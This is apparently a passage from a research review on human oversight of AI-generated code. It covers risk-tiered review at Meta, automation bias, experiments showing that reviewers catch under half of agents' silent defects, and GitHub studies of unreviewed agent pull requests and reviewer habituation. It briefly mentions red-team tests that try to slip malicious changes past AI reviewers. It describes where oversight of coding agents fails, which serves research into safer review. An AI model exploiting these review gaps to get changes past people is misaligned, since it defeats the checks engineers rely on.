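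The Decoder reported in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The claim was widely reported, but Amazon denied it to Fortune (2026), so the rule may not exist.

### Matching the review to the risk

Meta's system, which Adams and colleagues call RADAR, sorts changes into three levels: no human review, human review after merging, and full review before merging. An automated change must pass three checks to merge without human review:

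1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law, and anything that needs additional reviews. Some of Meta's AI tasks must also have gone 60 days without causing a production incident.
2. A statistical model ranks the change by its risk of causing an incident. AI tasks with strong safety records qualify if the change is among the safest 50%; most others must be among the safest 20%.
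3. An LLM reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. Any sign of risk, such as a possible logic error, sends the change to a person.

An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Changes submitted by human developers face a stricter default limit, the safest 5%. If a change passes, its author can merge it immediately, and a colleague reviews it later unless it also passes a further check. The limit may be stricter for human authors because their changes vary more, whereas an automated task such as deleting unused code is narrow and has a record that Meta can check.

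RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. Much of that gap could come from selection, because RADAR handles the changes that looked safest. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at (60/10) ÷ (40/90) = 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if both groups got the same review. Meta's figures show that a large company can run such a system, but not that automatic review is safer than human review.

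A smaller company can use the same idea. Suppose the checkout company merges 100 changes a week and a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. The company could divide the work as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Level 1: no routine human review | Level 2: review after merging | Level 3: review before merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Correct the spelling on a help page | Rearrange the order-history page | Change how payments are retried |
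| Before merging | Tests and an AI reviewer | The same, and the author reads every line | The same, and two people review the code and tests, one of them a payments specialist |
| After merging | A person reads one change in ten | A colleague reads it within two days | Engineers watch for duplicate charges |
| Changes per week | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Reviewers' time | 6 × 20 minutes = 2 hours | 30 × 30 minutes = 15 hours | 10 × 2 × 90 minutes = 30 hours |

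The total is 47 hours, slightly less than before, but each payment change now gets three hours of attention instead of half an hour. Level 2 suits only changes that the company can undo without lasting harm, because customers may use the code for two days before a colleague reads it.

The scheme depends on putting each change at the right level, which can't be judged reliably from the change's size or location. Suppose an agent shortens the wait for a bank's reply from 30 seconds to 3. This changes only one number in a settings file, but the function will now retry many payments that are still going through, so the change belongs at level 3. A rule based only on file names could easily miss it. Developers who want a quick merge also have a reason to understate the risk, so some companies use software to estimate it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes the tool Uber uses.

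Sampling helps a company find out whether its level 1 is too permissive. Anthropic logs every automated approval and has people check a sample weighted towards riskier code. It also tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them, and requires a person to approve their comments until they have proved reliable. But a small sample finds faults slowly. If 2% of the checkout company's level 1 changes are faulty, it merges about one faulty change a week, and one appears in the sample about every eight weeks.

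## How good are people at catching a model's mistakes?

In controlled experiments, reviewers find roughly 40% to 50% of the defects in the material they are given, and they are usually about as confident when they miss a defect as when they catch one. Some of the causes predate language models.

### Automation bias and lost vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over one's own checking or other evidence. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system failed to point out (errors of omission). A reviewer who believed that the payment function was "safe to call repeatedly" would make an error of commission. A reviewer who never thought about lost replies because the agent's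 tests didn't cover them would make an error of omission.

Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to work through all the evidence they already have. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that reviewers can approve a change without discovering that they don't understand the system, whereas programmers changing it by hand would discover this because they couldn't get far. Spinellis argues from psychology and offers no measurements of reviewers.

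Medical researchers have measured more directly than software researchers how wrong suggestions affect junior and senior reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In a simulated diagnostic study described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals did worse with incorrect AI recommendations than with none.

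People who supervise a reliable system for a long time have little to do and little reason to expect a fault, so their attention drifts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One had checked the output carefully at first but stopped after a run of good results: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation also takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails.

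### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Most rated themselves as intermediate, and the researchers did not require professional experience. Each participant used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two and visibly failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

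Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Treating the tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 51%. The fix rate varied widely between defects, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

The easiest task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with cancelled charges. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers followed every silent-defect task through the steps between looking and fixing:

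| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Nearly everyone checked something, but on 23 tasks they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. On five tasks, the participant had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

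Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had caught the defect. On 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 where they missed it, though some of that time must have gone into repairing it.

The experiment also gives weak evidence that people check more carefully just after a visible failure, and that one correct task is enough to make them less careful again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so the true drop could easily be smaller, or there may be no drop at all.

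### Wrong assertions

Assertions might be easier to check than whole functions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that developers review a model's assertions instead of reading all of its code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can do this. They gave each of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Half of the assertions were wrong.

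Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. The odds of a right judgement were 2.94 times as high for correct assertions, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

These programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Someone tossing a coin would have rejected both kinds equally often, so the programmers could tell the difference to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting.

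The worst result came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it would fail on the right answer, [1], because it required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Participants also took longer to reject wrong assertions than to accept them, 123 seconds against 97, so a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to accept a wrong one.

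Neither experiment included the same defects in code that participants believed a person had written, so they show that people miss many of a model's errors, but not that people would miss fewer of a colleague's. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) comes closer to a comparison. Developers in that experiment understood generated code less well than code they had written themselves, but they would also understand a colleague's code less well than their own. One participant said human-written code was easier to follow, but a model had generated the example they gave from the session.

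### Which reviewers do better

In the experiment with the coding agent, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the differences between groups are rough estimates. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

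These results may be compatible if knowing how a particular kind of code fails matters most. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical authorisation flaw that more senior participants missed. In its explanation, specific security knowledge and a habit of deliberate checking mattered more than seniority. The evidence comes from only a handful of people, but it supports choosing a payments specialist to review the payment function rather than whoever has been at the company longest.

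### When an AI reviewer has already commented

Many teams now have an AI reviewer comment on a pull request before a person reads it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such comments affect the human reviewer. They planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs. About a quarter to a third of the flaws were functional bugs, and the rest were problems with things like structure and documentation. 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started with no comments, a third started with GPT-4's comments, and a third started with a list of every planted flaw, which the developers believed a tool had generated.

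Developers who started from nothing found a median of 50% of the planted flaws. Those who started from GPT-4's comments also found 50%, even though the comments already pointed out 42% on average. If they had searched as well as the unaided reviewers and merely added the model's finds, and if the two sets of finds were unrelated, they should have reached about

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%.

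Real finds overlap more than that because some flaws are easy for everyone to spot, so 71% is too high a target. Still, the developers seem to have added little of their own. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and focused on the lines it had mentioned. Reviewers who started without GPT-4's comments commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started with them. One bug GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

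The sample was small, and the researchers estimate that GPT-4's comments had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a flaw, with a margin of error from about half the odds to twice the odds. The comments could therefore have done modest good or modest harm. GPT-4 is also an old model, and with a better AI reviewer it would matter less that people stop looking elsewhere, because developers who started from the complete list usually kept everything on it.

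The comments also didn't save time, whether they came from GPT-4 or from the complete list, because developers had to check each one against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in real work, in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer on a change when they could see AI-generated fixes for their own comments. They felt responsible for checking the fixes as well. The delay disappeared when the company showed the fixes to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

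### Does an AI label make reviewers more careful?

Labelling code as AI-generated at least makes reviewers look at it longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

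Participants spent up to 60% more time looking at labelled code. That meant about 15 extra seconds on a complex 25-line passage and almost none on very short ones. Several participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped people find more of them.

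The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some treated it as documentation. Others used it as a requirement to check the code against, which they could not have done with the label "AI-generated" alone.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling reviewers that an author had used AI affected their judgements. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. The researchers ruled out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company, where engineers rated authors who had used AI 9% less competent. Reviewers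 at that company who used AI themselves showed almost no penalty, and 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code.

Some of the engineers may have overlooked the note, which wasn't highlighted in the description of the change. They did respond to the author's job title, giving identical code higher marks for quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a "Principal" engineer rather than a junior one. As with the eye-tracking experiment, the researchers report ratings and comments, not the share of planted bugs that people found, so better detection isn't yet a reason to label AI-written code.

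### What might improve detection

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in an experiment with 199 people that such steps can reduce overreliance, but the participants were not reviewing code. Tufano and colleagues did not test their suggestion, and developers may not like it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers in a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to see the AI's review first.

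*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes another version, in which reviewers name the failure they expect before seeing the test results. This looks promising because it targets the step at which most people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment went wrong. One participant who caught a defect noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found that the code failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text instead of a prediction, and that an extra step under an impossible deadline leaves less time for thought.

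Explanations often fail to help people catch mistakes. Kaufman and Murali attached a plain-English comment to most of the assertions, expecting it to help, but even accurate comments did not significantly improve participants' judgments. When comments were incomplete, such as one saying that the result must be sorted but not that it must have no duplicates, participants judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference may be chance, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. They were still more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

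Explanations also take effort to check. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, regardless of their experience or the code's length, because they had to compare the AI's explanation with their own reading.

So far, planted errors work better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counts down where the program needs to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). Part of that correlation is expected, since a person who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong lines too. Every student got planted errors, so the study had no comparison group to show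 whether the errors made students more careful.

A company could still use planted errors to learn what share of defects its own reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for the people who check the work of AI agents inside AI companies, and says that nobody has yet run or published such a test on those reviewers. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

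The largest improvement in any of these experiments followed feedback. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, participants targeted their checks better but did not check more often. Practice and suspicion could each explain part of the gain (one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions"), and people seldom get feedback this quickly in real work.

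Keeping changes small and using a checklist are two of the most common pieces of advice, but none of these experiments varied the size of a change or gave reviewers a checklist. The results do suggest that a checklist should ask about specific cases. "Have you tested the code?" would not have helped the participants who reran the supplied example, but "What happens to the total after a refund?" might have.

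### Missed defects and false alarms

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect.

Suppose a team's reviewer checks 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective. They catch 60% of the defective changes (the reviewer's sensitivity) and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 20 | 50 |
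| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags (24%) are right. The reviewer wrongly flags just one in ten sound changes, but there are so many sound changes that these false flags outnumber the defects. Review cuts the share of changes that are defective from 5% to 2.3% among those approved, and 20 defects still get through.

If the author spends half an hour on each false alarm, the 95 false alarms take 47.5 hours, or about an hour and a half for every defect caught.

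The reviewer judges 885 of 1,000 changes correctly. Someone who approved every change without looking would judge 950 correctly, and so have higher overall accuracy. A team should therefore count missed defects and false alarms separately.

When a model makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the reviewer's flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes are defective, the same reviewer catches 6 and raises 99 false alarms, so fewer than 6% of the flags are right. Authors will learn to dispute the flags, and reviewers may stop raising them.

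### What short experiments can't show

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than a reviewer would expect at work. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were wrong, and the coding agent failed on four of six tasks. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert that a reviewer whose agent is right 98 times out of 100 doesn't have, so detection rates may be higher in the laboratory than in real work.

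These figures may also be too low. The participants were reading unfamiliar code for a small reward, and no customers would suffer if they missed a mistake. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have got more attention. At work, reviewers know the system and can ask the author, and a colleague or a later test may catch what they miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain more generally that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, while little research follows what people do in real projects.

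Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how reviewers' behaviour changes over hundreds of pull requests, or how their skills change over several years. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers in real projects approve more of agents' changes as they gain experience with them. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, software developers who learned a new Python library with AI did worse on a quiz about it than those who learned without AI. If this effect persists and extends to other skills, future reviewers could be worse at finding defects than the people in the short experiments.

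## How much AI-written code do people actually read?

Nobody knows exactly, because reading leaves no record. But public projects on GitHub record who commented on, approved and merged each pull request, and researchers have used those records to look for signs of human review. Their estimates of the share of AI agents' pull requests that a person took part in reviewing range from 16% to almost 90%. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers chose different projects, included different changes and defined reviewers differently.

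### One dataset, two opposite headlines

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, using AIDev, a public dataset from 2025 that many other researchers also use. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests, which could mean that projects accept agents' code without checking it.

In projects for which AIDev holds pull requests by both agents and people, however, the agents' pull requests were reviewed slightly more often. No review was recorded for 28.9% of them, compared with 34.5% of the people's.

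| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review |
|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% |
| By agents, remaining projects | 23,980 | 74.4% |
| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the third. Agents' pull requests went unreviewed 29% of the time in one group of projects and 74% in the other, so the project matters far more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. AIDev's human pull requests all come from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub users star projects they like), while its agent pull requests come from projects with as few as 100. A smaller project may have only one active developer, with nobody else to review the code. The 61.4% is the better estimate of how much agent work has no recorded review, but the 28.9% is more useful for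 judging whether reviewers treat agents differently from people.

These figures include reviews by AI tools. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, more than half of those reviewed had comments from AI alone, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. People took part in reviewing nearly equal shares, 30.1% of the agents' reviewed pull requests and 30.8% of those written by people. But they were the only reviewers on just 8.1% of the agents' reviewed pull requests, compared with 25.2% of those written by people.

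About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who gives that instruction may have read the code or may only have seen the test fail.

### Which changes the researchers include

A project's own developers can often merge their work without asking anyone, which lowers the review rate for human code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) therefore looks separately at 2,232 pull requests from contributors who had no permission to change the project themselves. Among these, 82.7% of the human pull requests got an outside review, compared with 63.6% of the agents'. Duma and colleagues found the opposite, but the two results could both be right if maintainers review a colleague's agent as they would the colleague but are less willing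 to spend time on a stranger's agent.

The comparison between agents and people also depends on whether researchers count all pull requests or only merged ones. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers, someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. But the published rates imply that, among merged changes, about 19% of the agents' and about 36% of the people's had no such approval, because people often merged their own work without it. Nearly all the agent changes came from one agent, Devin, so the results may differ for other agents.

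Researchers can also mistake an agent's work for a human's, because they usually recognise an agent by its account name or a marker in the pull request, and many developers leave neither. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) identifies 27,842 pull requests with undisclosed agent work and 10,779 with disclosed agent work. Projects merged 87.4% of the undisclosed ones and 76.3% of the disclosed ones. A researcher who relied on disclosure would count the larger group, which was also merged more often, as human work.

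### Is the person who asked for the code a reviewer?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) followed 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by AI agents had no human review. By February, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for changes written by humans. Projects seem to have chosen which changes to leave unreviewed based on risk. Among projects that merged some changes without human review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without it, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes.

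However, a change counts as reviewed in this trend even if the only person who took part was the one who asked the agent for it. The researchers also broke the merged changes down by who took part:

| People in the discussion | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who submitted or requested it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
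| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The "nobody" figures are higher than the February ones because this table weights every project equally, and busy projects review more of their changes than quiet ones. The agent figures also include the early months, when projects skipped review more often.

The conclusion from the second row reverses depending on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the person who requested the change is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of the agents' changes got an independent review, compared with 48.0% of the people's. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%.

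Which view is right depends on the error. A developer who asked for the payment function and then reads the agent's code could well notice a misspelt variable or a missing test, because they didn't write those lines. They are unlikely to notice that the code treats a lost reply as a refused payment, because their own request didn't say that the two differ. GitHub takes the stricter view and doesn't count the requester's approval.

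### A theory of why reviews get shallower

Agarwal and colleagues found that their figures could support opposite interpretations, so they built a theory of what might explain them. They gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, had an LLM label the arguments in a sample of 3,100, and then connected 26 factors with 67 relationships by hand. Much of the theory depends on the depth of review, meaning how much attention a reviewer gives a change.

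The volume of AI-written code is the most direct cause of shallow review. Agents can produce code faster than a team can add reviewers, so reviewers have less time for each change and start to skim. Long hours of reviewing also wear down their motivation, which makes their next review even shallower.

AI-written code also tends to look clean and conventional, and reviewers may take that polish as a sign of quality and approve the code sooner. Reviewers who have seen an agent give inconsistent results may instead read every line, which slows the review.

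The third influence is missing intent. When a colleague writes code, the reviewer can ask what it is meant to do and check it against the answer. An agent's code may contain choices that no person made. The reviewer then has to work out its purpose, which is slow and tiring, and may still have nothing to judge the code against after reading it closely.

In this theory, skimming also reinforces itself, because reviewers who skim learn less about the system and are then less able to review the next change in depth.

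All of this comes from what practitioners write, and nobody has tested it. Much of it is written by vocal early adopters and companies with tools to sell, and some may be LLM output. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers modest support. In it, 51% of the developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. These figures also reflect developers' opinions rather than observations of reviews.

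The theory as a whole would be hard to refute, because a team's skills and policies could change the outcome in either direction. Its individual links are easier to test. For example, researchers could plant the same defect in a tidy and an untidy version of a code change, then compare how long reviewers spend on each version and how many find the defect.

### Do reviewers relax with experience?

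*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people across 11,429 reviews. Each person reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of a reviewer's history to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comparing the first half of each history with the second gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

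The paper's preferred explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers who keep seeing acceptable code gradually review it less carefully. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, so a change in size doesn't explain the rise in their approval rates either. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

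The rival explanation is that the agents improved, or that their users learned to give them better tasks and instructions. Even an attentive reviewer would then approve more and comment less, because the code would have fewer problems. The fall in comments is therefore consistent with both explanations, and the researchers had no measure of code quality that could distinguish them.

In the study, approvals followed the number of reviews a person had already done rather than the calendar date. This counts against better models as the full explanation, since a new model reaches experienced and inexperienced reviewers at the same time. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that teams learned to use the models better, because a team that has worked with an agent for longer probably writes better requests and also has reviewers with more reviews behind them. Half of the reviewers had done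 17 reviews or fewer, too few to reliably separate the effect of experience from that of date for any one person.

In September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. Vaguer or more repetitive comments might be a sign of fading attention, but the paper found no steady decline in variety of words, amount of information, references to particular code or requests for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long at the start and 17.5 at the end. Each reviewer's style changed over time, but not in a common direction. Changes in approval also came before changes in how technical the comments were, so a team couldn't rely on wording as an early warning.

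When reviewers comment, they write as specifically as before, which weakens the case for habituation. It doesn't rule habituation out, because the most harm would come from silent approvals, which contain no text to analyse. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers took more care or that the code needed more repair.

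The habituation result and the Carnegie Mellon trend can both be true because they measure different things. More of the agents' changes can get some human review while experienced reviewers give each one less attention. The periods also barely overlap, because the habituation data end in July 2025 and most of the fall in unreviewed changes came later.

### What an approval proves

An approval shows that an account with the right permission accepted a particular version of the code at a particular time, but not that anyone opened the diff, ran the program or understood the code. On GitHub, that account may now be Copilot's.

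The code that is merged may not be the version a reviewer approved. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, explains that GitHub can cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards, but only where the project has protection rules turned on.

The time between code appearing and being approved sets an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent reading it. Someone who approves 2,000 lines within 30 seconds of their appearance hasn't read them. But a long delay doesn't prove that anyone read the code. In the habituation data, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that wait was probably time in a queue.

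A specific comment is better evidence that someone read the code. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) checked 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one example, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. A reviewer needs to know the project to write that. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many references. Comments on human pull requests showed a similar pattern. A sound change may need no comment, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read it.

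People may also read the code before the pull request exists. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent changes by hand and found that 79.1% had no visible round of feedback and no reviewer edits. Reviewers gave feedback on, or edited, 29 of Copilot's 49 changes but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. This difference may partly reflect how people use the two products. According to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, a Codex user starts a task and reviews the result before opening a pull request, whereas a developer assigns Copilot an issue and then reviews its work. Any reading the Codex user does beforehand leaves no trace on GitHub.

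Rejections are hard to interpret too. Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejected pull requests. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them, for example by breaking a test. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate or having been replaced by another change. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers are reading carefully, or that the agent writes bad code.

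*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that uses an LLM and fixed rules to judge whether a pull request contains evidence of suitable tests and checks. The tool scored agents' pull requests higher than people's, but part of the difference seemed to come from how the pull requests were presented. It agreed with human labels 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of check, which was below the 80% the researchers had required.

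### Fixes after the merge

If people approve code without reading it properly, some of the defects should turn up later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed a problem an earlier one had introduced. They required both to change the same file, then used human checks and an LLM to confirm the link. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 4.5% had a confirmed fix within 30 days.

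When both groups were restricted to the same period, fixes followed 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The difference could come from worse code, weaker review or quicker discovery of faults. The review records don't help much in deciding among these. Within a project, time under review had no detectable effect on whether a change later needed a fix. Changes with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing one, presumably because difficult changes get more discussion and contain more faults.

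The count includes only defects that someone noticed and repaired within a month. The double-charging payment function might run longer than that before anyone connects the complaints to the code. A fix also doesn't mean that a person read the code, because agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes.

### How long the code lasts

Rahman and colleagues tested the fear that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, developers or agents had modified 28.0% of the lines agents wrote and 34.5% of the lines people wrote, with each pull request weighted equally. The hazard ratio was 0.83, so at any given time after the merge, an unmodified line from an agent was about 17% less likely to change than one from a person in the same project.

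If every line counts equally instead, the ratio is 0.91 and the difference is consistent with chance. The researchers use an invented project to show why weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but the code from only 1% of the pull requests.

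Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as finding that people modify agents' code less often. The safer conclusion is that agents' code doesn't change sooner than code written by people. Agents' code lasts longer only under some ways of counting, and mainly when it comes from Copilot or Codex.

The same team then ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) to test how much such choices matter. For the agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, the size of the effect changed but its direction almost never did. For Devin, the conclusion depended on whether the researchers treated every line as independent. When they did, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner. When they accounted for the fact that one edit often changes many lines, only three did, no more than they got by shuffling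 the labels at random.

Small errors in a tool can also produce a false finding. To learn why developers had changed the code, the team searched commit messages for keywords, including "auth" for security work. The search also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their messages. The share of changes that appeared preventive was 29.7% for agents' code and 18.8% for people's. With whole-word matching, the shares fell to 3.9% and 3.5%.

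Even a firm result on survival wouldn't show how good the code is or how carefully anyone had reviewed it. Code can last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Later edits are better evidence of reading. People made most of the changes to agents' code under every counting method the team tried. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened most of the fixes, but they counted only confirmed repairs within 30 days, whereas this team counted later edits of every kind. The median delay for lines that changed was about 40 days, so a developer may be reading some of this code closely for the first time more than a month after the project merged it.

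## Can human review keep up, and can tests or other models take over?

Developers who adopt AI tools write many times as much code as before but release only slightly more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this gap for more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people in the same year with no visible AI use were using it privately.

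### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish.

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
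| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
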